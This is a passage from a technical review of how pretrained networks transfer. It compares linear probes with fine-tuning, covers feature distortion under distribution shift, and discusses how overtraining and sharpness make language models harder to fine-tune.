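One reversal doesn't show that probes are bad predictors in general. Marks and colleagues tested 26 self-supervised networks, all ResNet-50s or ViT-Bases pretrained on ImageNet, on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. They measured rank correlations between the networks' results with a linear probe, a nearest-neighbor classifier on the frozen features, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of ImageNet's labels.

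Averaged over frozen and fine-tuned tests on the other datasets, the ImageNet linear probe was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.85. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a worse predictor, even of fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. Its correlation with that accuracy was only 0.73 on datasets with new categories and 0.61 on familiar categories in new styles, such as drawings. The probes did better and take much less compute. The best predictor of fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets was fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is because those datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet.

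These correlations are compatible with the reversal between MAE and contrastive networks, because a correlation of 0.85 across 26 networks of very different quality can occur even when a few families are misranked.

Marks and colleagues also argue that architecture matters more than the kind of pretraining in explaining why MAE and its relatives gain so much from fine-tuning. In their data, every ViT, including the non-generative ones, gained more from fine-tuning than the overall trend predicted. DINO and MoCo v3 each have a ResNet and a ViT version, and for both methods the ResNet was below the trend and the ViT was above it. Architecture probably explains some of the gap, but it can't explain the reversal between MAE and DINO, because both use ViT-Base.

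In their study, normalizing the activations before the new head could greatly improve fine-tuned accuracy on small datasets, mainly for networks whose activations have uneven scales, such as MaskFeat, another masked model. Without this step, the tomato grower might fine-tune a masked network for a few hundred steps, see a poor result and wrongly blame the pretraining.

In other fields the evidence is mixed, and it often answers a slightly different question:

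- *GENEB* (2026) ranked 11 models of DNA sequences with a linear and a small nonlinear probe, and the rankings agreed almost perfectly (0.964). The nonlinear probe was barely better on average, so the problem of hidden nonlinear information is not universal. The benchmark leaves open whether the ranking survives fine-tuning.
- In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), the more linearly a language model encoded a kind of fact before fine-tuning, the better that kind generalized afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.87. This compares kinds of fact within one model and doesn't rank models.
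- *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) used image networks as components of models that answer questions about pictures. Higher probe accuracy did not reliably mean better answers. A ViT-Base beat a ViT-Small on the probes and did worse in the combined model.

### Kidney scans

Large gaps between frozen and fine-tuned results also occur without masked pretraining. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used SuPreM, a network pretrained on labeled abdominal CT scans to outline organs. They froze it and fitted a logistic regression at each of five depths to predict whether a kidney was abnormal. The best depth, the second deepest, reached an AUC of 0.605, where AUC is the probability that an abnormal kidney gets a higher score than a normal one and 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning the network reached 0.840.

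That comparison overstates the effect of fine-tuning because the fine-tuned network also received a map outlining the kidneys and any suspected cysts and tumors. Without the map, on scans cropped to the kidneys, fine-tuning averaged 0.712, so more than half of the gap may come from the map.

Probe scores also showed which network would fine-tune best, though they were poor estimates of the accuracy after fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues compared SuPreM with VoCo, a network of the same design pretrained contrastively on 160,000 scans, and with an untrained copy. The best probes scored 0.605, 0.556 and 0.544 respectively. After fine-tuning for the harder task of describing individual lesions, SuPreM averaged 0.771, VoCo 0.530 and the untrained network 0.551. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs.

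### Optimizers

Pretrained networks can also differ because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, a recent optimizer, treats each layer's update as a matrix and gives all its directions equal strength. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared it with the standard optimizers Adam and SGD. They pretrained a ResNet-18 and a small ViT on ImageNet, then trained linear heads on the frozen features to classify satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat both in all eight cases. They also pretrained language models of 124 and 354 million parameters and fine-tuned all their weights on three instruction datasets, and Muon beat Adam every time.

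Muon did best both with frozen features and with fine-tuning, but Ruan and colleagues tested the image networks only with frozen features and the language models only with fine-tuning. Their results therefore can't show whether frozen features and fine-tuning would rank the same networks in the same order.

They link Muon's advantage to *effective rank*, which measures how evenly the activations use their directions:

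$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j q_j\log q_j\Big),$$

where $q_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the total squared size of the activations. It is 1 if a single direction carries everything and $k$ if $k$ directions share it equally. Averaged over the layers of the small ViT, it was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. Muon had the highest effective rank and the best transfer, but the measure puts the other two in the wrong order, because the ViT pretrained with Adam transferred better than the one pretrained with SGD. Like the condition number of the tangent kernel, effective rank ignores the labels.

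## Good features damaged by fine-tuning under distribution shift

Masked autoencoders performed much better with fine-tuning than with a linear probe, but those comparisons mostly tested networks on images similar to the ones they had just been trained on. On different images, fine-tuning can do worse than leaving the features frozen, especially when the pretrained features were good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why and tests a simple remedy.

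### Training on black bears, testing on polar bears

*Distribution shift* means that a model's test data come from a different distribution than its downstream training data. In Living-17, one of the datasets Kumar and colleagues used, a classifier sorts photographs into 17 kinds of animal. The bears in the training set are black bears and sloth bears. An *in-distribution* test uses new photographs of these two species, and an *out-of-distribution* test uses brown and polar bears, which the classifier should still label as bears.

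They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones. The pretrained networks were ResNet-50s and a ViT-B/16. Some had learned by contrastive pretraining, and others were versions of CLIP, which learns to match web images with their captions. They tried several learning rates for fine-tuning and chose the best one using held-out in-distribution images, so the shifted images were not used in training or tuning.

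Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on in-distribution images, compared with 82.9% for a linear probe. On the shifted images, fine-tuning fell to 59.3% and the probe to 66.2%. The last column of the table gives results for the remedy, which trains the head first and then all the weights.

| Training images | Shifted test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
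| CIFAR-10 | STL (similar photographs) | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (close imitation of CIFAR-10) | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Living-17 | other species of the same animals | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | other members of each category | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
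| ImageNet | four variants (average) | 48.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| **Average over ten shifts** | | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

(The last ImageNet figure is worked out from the overall average.)

The linear probe did better on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible. The average gap of seven points comes mostly from DomainNet, where the probe led by 24 points, and two ImageNet variants, where it led by 18 each. On the other shifts, the two methods were usually within a few points of each other.

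### How a new head distorts the features

Take a network $f(x) = v^TBx$, where $B$ is the feature layer and $v$ the head. A gradient step on the squared error for one training example $(x, y)$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the features by

$$\Delta B = 2\eta\,(y - v^TBx)\,v\,x^T.$$

If the head is random, the error $y - v^TBx$ is large even when the features are perfect, so fine-tuning changes the features a lot, in a direction that depends on the random head. Because each gradient update to $B$ contains the factor $x^T$, $\Delta B\,u$ is zero for any input $u$ orthogonal to every training input, and the features of $u$ do not change.

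Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data while fitting the head to those changed features. Inputs that the training data did not cover keep their old features, which the head does not match. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correct answer is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and the pretrained network has a single feature that already computes this sum, so the right head is 1. The training inputs all lie along the first axis, so fine-tuning can change the feature's first weight, $b$, but not its second, which stays at 0.8. The shifted test input is $(0, 1)$, for which the correct answer is 0.8.

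With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $v^2 - b^2$ at its starting value, as it did between neighboring layers of the deep linear network. Training stops when $vb = 0.6$, because the network then fits the training data perfectly. If the head starts at 0, $v^2 - b^2$ is $-0.36$, and the two equations give $v = 0.67$ and $b = 0.90$. The network's output for the shifted input is $0.67 \times 0.8 \approx 0.53$.

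| Training | Starting head | Final head | Final feature weights | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | any | 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.80 |
| All weights | 0 | 0.67 | 0.90, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| All weights | 2 | 1.93 | 0.31, 0.8 | 1.55 |
| All weights | −1 | −1 | −0.6, 0.8 | −0.80 |
| Head first, then all weights | any | 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.80 |

When the head starts at −1, the network flips the feature's first weight and keeps the wrong head, so its output on the shifted input has the wrong sign. All five networks fit the training inputs exactly, so we could not distinguish them using a validation set of similar inputs.

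This error comes from the mismatch between a new head and the features, whereas the negative transfer in Tahir and colleagues' linear network came from keeping the old head.

### The two-layer result and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning has this problem in two-layer linear networks of any size. The correct function is $w_\star^Tx = v_\star^TB_\star x$, where $B_\star$ computes $k$ ideal features from $d$ inputs. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained features $B_0$ and a head $v_0$. The training inputs span a subspace of fewer than $d-k$ dimensions, and the shifted inputs vary in all $d$. The error on shifted inputs, $L_{\text{ood}}$, then satisfies

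$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove the bound. Its terms are:

- $\epsilon$ is the distance between the pretrained and the ideal features, ignoring rotations.
- $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^Tv_\star)^2 - (v_\star^Tv_\star)^2|$ measures how far the head starts from the right one.
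- $\theta$ is the largest angle between the space the pretrained features read and the directions without training data. Its cosine is 0 if some feature reads only directions that the training data cover.
- $\sigma_{\min}$ is the average squared size of the shifted inputs in the direction where they vary least.

In the two-dimensional example with a head starting at 0, the bound is 0.20 if the shifted inputs have unit variance in every direction, and the actual root error is 0.27. Strictly, the theorem needs a third input coordinate here, which can be irrelevant to the task. With a head starting at −1, $\varphi$ is 0 and the bound gives no information, although the actual root error is 1.6. The formula shows that harm is unavoidable in some cases, but it is a poor estimate of the amount.

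A linear probe on perfect features has no error on the shifted inputs, as long as the training data contain some information about every feature. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's shifted error therefore becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning has lower error than the probe if the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can adjust them to fit.

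The probe's advantage depends on good features. If the pretrained feature in the example had weights 0.8 and 0.6, the probe would predict 0.45 for the shifted input instead of 0.8. Fine-tuning would predict 0.54 from a starting head of 1 and 0.36 from a starting head of 0, so it could do better or worse than the probe.

### How well real networks fit the account

Kumar and colleagues measured how far the ResNet-50 features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear theory features do not move at all in directions the fine-tuning data does not cover. On DomainNet, where fine-tuning did the most damage, the distances were about 100 times larger, but that network was a CLIP model, and its activations may simply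 be on a larger scale.

The prediction about early stopping mostly held. Choosing fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point using the shifted test data, which would be cheating in practice, raised its average accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.3%. The probe, with its penalty chosen the same way, averaged 67.1%. On the satellite images, however, fine-tuning beat the probe, 40.2% to 37.1%.

They also tested the condition on feature quality by repeating the Living-17 experiment with an older contrastive network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse.

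| Pretrained network | Linear probe, shifted | Fine-tuning, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Older (MoCo-v1) | 66% | 71% |
| Newer (MoCo-v2) | 82.2% | 77.8% |

The better features added 16 points to the probe's accuracy and 7 to that of fine-tuning, which reversed their order. The newer features were so good on Living-17 partly because the dataset consists of ImageNet images. Pretraining on ImageNet, without labels, had already exposed the network to photographs of brown and polar bears.

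### Training the head first

In the two-dimensional example, a head of 1 gives zero training error, so the gradient is zero and later fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features, some error remains, but it is much smaller than the error caused by a random head. The remedy is therefore to fit a linear probe, use it as the starting head, and then train all the weights. This takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

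This raised the average accuracy on shifted images from 59.3% to 68.9%, higher than the linear probe's. In-distribution accuracy was also slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning (85.7% against 85.1%). The features moved much less than under ordinary fine-tuning. On Living-17, they moved by about 0.001 on average, roughly a twentieth as far.

The remedy did not always recover the full loss. With two CLIP networks on Living-17, it closed 86% and 75% of the gap to the probe. On the satellite images, it reached 51.8% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the features were not good enough to be worth preserving.

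*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), an outside test, found a similar but less decisive result. It compared seven alternatives to standard fine-tuning and found mixed effects overall, but training the head first kept CLIP robust to several kinds of visual change.

### What feature quality predicts under shift

Feature quality largely determines how well frozen features do on shifted data, but fine-tuned accuracy also depends on how one trains the network. Kumar and colleagues compared several ways to reuse the same ResNet-50 on Living-17:

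| Method | In-distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.1% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning, ten times higher learning rate for the head | 97.2% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| Head first, then all weights | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| Training from scratch | 92.4% | 58.2% |

The four kinds of fine-tuning differ by less than a point in-distribution and by almost five points on the shifted images. The higher learning rate helps because the head adapts before the features have moved far. In the two-dimensional example where the head starts at 0, it raises the output for the shifted input from 0.53 to 0.72.

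Even for frozen features, $\Pi^*$ computed on shifted images is an imperfect predictor, because it measures whether some head would work on those images, while the actual head learned from the training images. For example, a feature that responds to dark fur would help the head recognize black bears but mislead it about polar bears. The tomato grower's 500 photographs might all come from one greenhouse, so the grower would learn more by fitting the probe on them and testing it on a few dozen labeled leaves from another greenhouse.

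### Larger models and partial updates

Larger networks still lose robustness when fine-tuned. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, compared ways to fine-tune on ImageNet and tested them on the same four shifted variants. They used CLIP networks of two sizes and SigLIP 2, a newer network also trained on images and captions.

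| Network | Method | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | no fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| | fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| | with a penalty on feature changes | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | fine-tuning | 84.7% | 65.2% |
| | with Morelli and colleagues' own penalty | 86.5% | 76.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | fine-tuning | 82.8% | 60.5% |
| | averaged with the pretrained weights | 84.8% | 72.8% |

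Without fine-tuning, CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Fine-tuning the smaller network raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but left average accuracy on the shifted datasets unchanged. Within that average, accuracy rose 10 points on ImageNetV2 and fell 6 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. The CKA similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning was only 0.40. A plain penalty on the squared change in the final features kept the similarity at 1.00 and improved both ImageNet and average shifted accuracy, which supports the idea that feature distortion causes the damage. Morelli and colleagues' more elaborate penalty, which uses a sparse autoencoder to decide which changes to allow, scored only 0.1 points higher than the plain one on both measures.

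Training only a few weights also reduces the damage. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, tuned the same CLIP ViT-B/16 on 100 images per ImageNet class. Full fine-tuning reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 42.5% on the shifted sets, while LoRA reached 76.6% and 55.9%. Seven other methods that train few weights averaged between 54.7% and 56.9% on the shifted sets.

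Mai and colleagues built their starting head from CLIP's text descriptions of the classes instead of using a random one. That head is already a good classifier, but full fine-tuning still scored about 17 points below the 59.5% that Morelli and colleagues report for the untouched network. A bad starting head therefore can't be the whole explanation. Long training on a limited set of images probably distorts features too. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones reversed the ranking, so that full fine-tuning beat the partial methods on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

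Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite of Kumar and colleagues' result on DomainNet. They trained a ViT-Base on one of DomainNet's six image styles and tested it on the others. The linear probe had the lowest accuracy (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). LoRA and four other partial methods were close together in between.

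The likely reason is the pretraining data. Li and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, while Kumar and colleagues used CLIP for DomainNet because it was pretrained on a wide variety of photographs and drawings. Kumar and colleagues had warned that a probe might not outperform fine-tuning with features from ImageNet alone. The choice of layer may matter as well, since Odonnat and colleagues found that a ViT's last layer is a weaker source of features for unfamiliar images.

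Fine-tuning also helps on shifted data when the pretrained model is poor at the task. On camera-trap photographs of animals, Morelli and colleagues' CLIP model scored 11.0 out of 100 on new camera locations before fine-tuning and 35.6 after. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) shows that pretraining quality also affects LoRA's error in a simplified model, through a single number that acts like noise.

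Robotics provides the clearest recent evidence that a new module can damage a pretrained network, although not all of this evidence involves distribution shift. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence added a randomly initialized module that outputs robot movements to PaliGemma, a model pretrained on images and text. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that gradients from the new module slowed training and made the robot worse at following instructions in everyday language. For example, when told to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

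Freezing the pretrained model gave a 0% success rate because its features lacked information that the robot needed. The successful method blocked the new module's gradients and trained the pretrained model on a simpler version of the same task, predicting movements as if they were words. Adding ordinary image-and-text data to the training also helped the model follow instructions, even without blocking the gradients.

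In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a robot model built on the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They added a head that predicts where the gripper will touch an object. The model succeeded in 93.1% of simulated tasks without the extra head, in 85.5% when the head's gradients reached the pretrained network, and in 96.2% with the best design that blocked them. The pretrained network learned from the main task in all three cases, so the improvement came from blocking the head's gradients, not from freezing the features.

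## Language models that improve with pretraining but fine-tune worse

Fine-tuning can distort an image network's good features, and in some language models the damage from fine-tuning grows as pretraining improves the model. Studies of this effect judge feature quality by the performance of the *base model*, the network after pretraining and before fine-tuning, instead of computing $\Pi^*(k)$. They measure either its loss at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) or its accuracy on standard sets of questions.

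$\Pi^*(k)$ would be awkward here because next-token prediction has one class for every token in the vocabulary. With 2,000 activations and a vocabulary of 50,000, quality could not exceed 2,000/50,000 = 0.04, however good the features. Using the base model's score instead is convenient, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because that score depends on the output layer and on how well the model handles the question format, as well as on the features. If a model with a better base score does worse after fine-tuning, we can't tell from the score whether its features suit the new task less well or whether fine-tuning has damaged them.

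### OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same *instruction tuning*, which is fine-tuning on examples of helpful replies. They then tested the fine-tuned models on AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and on ten general benchmarks, including ARC (school science questions) and PIQA (physical common sense). They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

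The base model kept improving as pretraining continued to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and 2% lower on ARC than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. Overall, it did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*, meaning that beyond some point, more pretraining lowers a model's performance after it is later modified.

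They also fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images. Scores on the image task kept rising with more pretraining, but longer pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned model worse on PIQA, which was unrelated to the fine-tuning. Overtraining can therefore make a fine-tuned model worse at older abilities without hurting the task it was fine-tuned for.

Two of these public models, each with 7 billion parameters, showed no such drop with up to 3 trillion tokens. That is a weak test, because it amounts to about 430 tokens per parameter, while the drop in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. The public checkpoints also came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of a lower learning rate.

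### Noise and small models

To remove the second problem, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on budgets of 4 to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They measured *perplexity* on C4, the web text used for pretraining. A perplexity of 20 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

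Springer and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the spread of the weights before training. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained on more tokens, which they call *progressive sensitivity*. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so a longer-trained model is still better after noise is added. Later, sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, so perplexity after noise follows a U-shaped curve, even though perplexity without noise falls throughout. With stronger noise, perplexity reaches its minimum after fewer tokens of pretraining.

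Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The higher the rate, the more C4 perplexity rose and the sooner the curve turned upward. In practice, people tune the learning rate, and a longer-trained model might do well with a lower one. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, choosing the rate that gave each model the best result on the new task:

| Fine-tuning data | C4 perplexity eventually worse | New task eventually worse |
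|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | yes | no |
| StarCoder (Python code) | yes | no |
| SIQA (social common sense) | no | no |
| MR (film reviews) | yes | no |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | yes | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | no | yes |

On most of the datasets, tuning the learning rate did not prevent overtraining, but the harm was usually to abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Longer pretraining hurt performance on the new task itself in only two of six cases. A learning rate below the best one can delay the damage to C4 perplexity, but the model then learns the new task less well.

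*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found a related fragility in OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on GSM8K. Small disturbances early in fine-tuning can lead two copies of a model to different solutions, separated by a barrier of high loss. Longer pretraining could raise that barrier, whereas it had made fine-tuning more stable in small image networks.

### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues then analyzed a two-layer linear network, $W_1W_2$, with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, that learns a matrix $A^{\text{pre}}$. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$, are the strengths of $d$ separate features. When its starting weights are small, the network learns the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

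Learning feature $n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the pretraining error. But the network stores the feature as a factor of $\sqrt{\sigma_n}$ in each layer, and each factor amplifies noise in the other layer. If every weight receives noise of standard deviation $\gamma$, learning the feature changes the expected error by

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2 .$$

Learning it therefore makes the noisy network worse when $\sigma_n$ is below $2d\gamma^2$. The table shows an example with $d = 4$, strengths of 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and $\gamma = 0.25$, so the threshold is 0.5.

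| Features learned | $\Pi^*$, all features | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.20 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.05 |

Feature quality rises at every step, and the error without noise falls at every step. The error with noise is lowest after two features.

The fine-tuning task uses the same features as the pretraining task, but feature $n$ has strength $\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}$ instead of $\sigma_n$. If pretraining has learned the feature, fine-tuning moves it to the new strength, which adds $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}-\sigma_n)^2$ to the error on the pretraining task. If pretraining has not learned it, the feature stays at zero and contributes $\sigma_n^2$ to that error. Learning a feature therefore makes the model worse at the pretraining task after fine-tuning if the new strength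 is more than twice the old one. Springer and colleagues prove that overtraining is inevitable if all the features learned late in pretraining are much stronger in the new task, unless a penalty keeps fine-tuning close to the pretrained function. The penalty delays overtraining but worsens performance on the new task.

The theorem concerns only the old task. Without the penalty, and given enough fine-tuning steps, every extra feature lowers the error on the new task too, because fine-tuning cannot create a missing feature. The linear model therefore explains well why abilities outside the fine-tuning data decline, but not why OLMo-1B also got worse on AlpacaEval.

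### Learning rates and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the cause of progressive sensitivity, starting with the fine-tuning learning rate. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on a dataset of helpful replies at a range of constant learning rates. At equal training loss, the models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general ability, as measured by six benchmarks.

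To see whether the features had changed, Rofin and colleagues recorded the activations of a layer before and after fine-tuning. For each model they took the $k$ directions along which the centered activations varied most. If the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{FT}}$ are those directions, the *mean principal angle* is

$$\text{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\big(\sigma_i(Q_{\text{base}}\,Q_{\text{FT}}^T)\big),$$

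where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, here the cosine of one angle between the two sets of directions. If two models share one of two directions and the other has tilted by 30 degrees, the mean is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. At equal training loss, higher learning rates gave larger angles.

The measure tracks directions in activation space, so it would also register a harmless rotation that leaves the eigenfunctions unchanged. Rofin and colleagues also tried CKA, which ignores rotations, but found its values too noisy during fine-tuning. Larger angles are linked to lost ability, which suggests that at least part of the rotation is harmful.

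Rofin and colleagues found that, within a single update, the angle by which the features rotated grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while each further increase in step size reduced the loss by less. A run with large steps therefore rotates the features further by the time it reaches a given loss. They saw a similar effect in a diagonal linear network, where large steps erased coordinates that only pretraining had used.

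The other half of the explanation concerns the *sharpness* of the pretrained model, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only where sharpness is below $2/\eta$, and in many networks sharpness climbs to about that value and stays there. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit from 200 to 2,000, so a network can settle at a much sharper point. Language models use adaptive optimizers, for which this relation is only a rough guide.

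Calculating the Hessian of a large model takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by measuring how much the model's predictions changed when they added Gaussian noise to its weights. This is close to the test that Springer and colleagues used to find progressive sensitivity. Sharpness rose during the pretraining of five public models. In two of them, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then jumped. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning and the rotation of the features also increased at that point.

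This suggests that the falling learning rate in OLMo-1B's pretraining helped cause its overtraining. Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and they fine-tuned mostly models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The falling rate also can't explain overtraining by itself in any simple way, because it fell to zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small models, and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. Longer runs with that schedule spend more steps at low rates, which might account for the difference.

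### Pretraining for flatter solutions

If sharpness causes forgetting, pretraining that avoids sharp solutions should reduce it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, and $H$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. If pretraining has brought the gradient close to zero and the change is small, the loss rises by approximately

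$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^TH\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

Forgetting then depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature $\kappa$ in the direction of movement.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors regions where nearby weights also have a low loss, but it roughly doubles the compute.

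They fine-tuned the models on five datasets at many learning rates and compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. When the 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning it on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM. The gap widened with more pretraining. Two changes that need less compute than SAM also reduced forgetting: a higher peak learning rate and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining. The base model was best when the decay took up 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest period they tried.

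The SAM models forgot less than the AdamW models even when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same base loss, so the difference isn't just a result of SAM learning more slowly and producing models like earlier AdamW checkpoints. How easily fine-tuning disturbs a network's features is therefore separate from how good they are, at least as far as base loss measures feature quality. Neither a base score nor $\Pi^*(k)$ would measure this property, because both describe the network before any fine-tuning update.

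The formula is only rough and usually overestimated the damage, by a larger margin at larger token budgets. The curvature along the direction of fine-tuning was still lower in the SAM models, as the explanation requires.

Watts and colleagues also tested a cheaper version on OLMo-2-1B, a newer model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its pretraining for 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the original recipe. The SAM model was slightly worse as a base model, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2, but it lost less of that score afterwards:

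| Later modification | Less forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (math) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (math) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 40% |

(For MusicPile, a dataset of music, the paper reports an improvement in one place and none in another.)

### Recipes for larger models

Tests on models of several billion parameters support the idea that the best base model need not be the best one to fine-tune, though the differences are smaller. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with seven learning-rate schedules, including a constant rate. At 8 billion parameters, the base model trained at a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best of the others on benchmarks, but after instruction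 tuning it scored 1.1 points above the best of the others. At 1 billion parameters, it was 1.7 points behind before tuning and 0.3 points ahead afterward. The advantage after tuning persisted when the smaller model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and found it two to three times higher in models whose learning rate had decayed during pretraining. Sharpness correlated with the score after fine-tuning at −0.71, but across only a handful of learning rate schedules.

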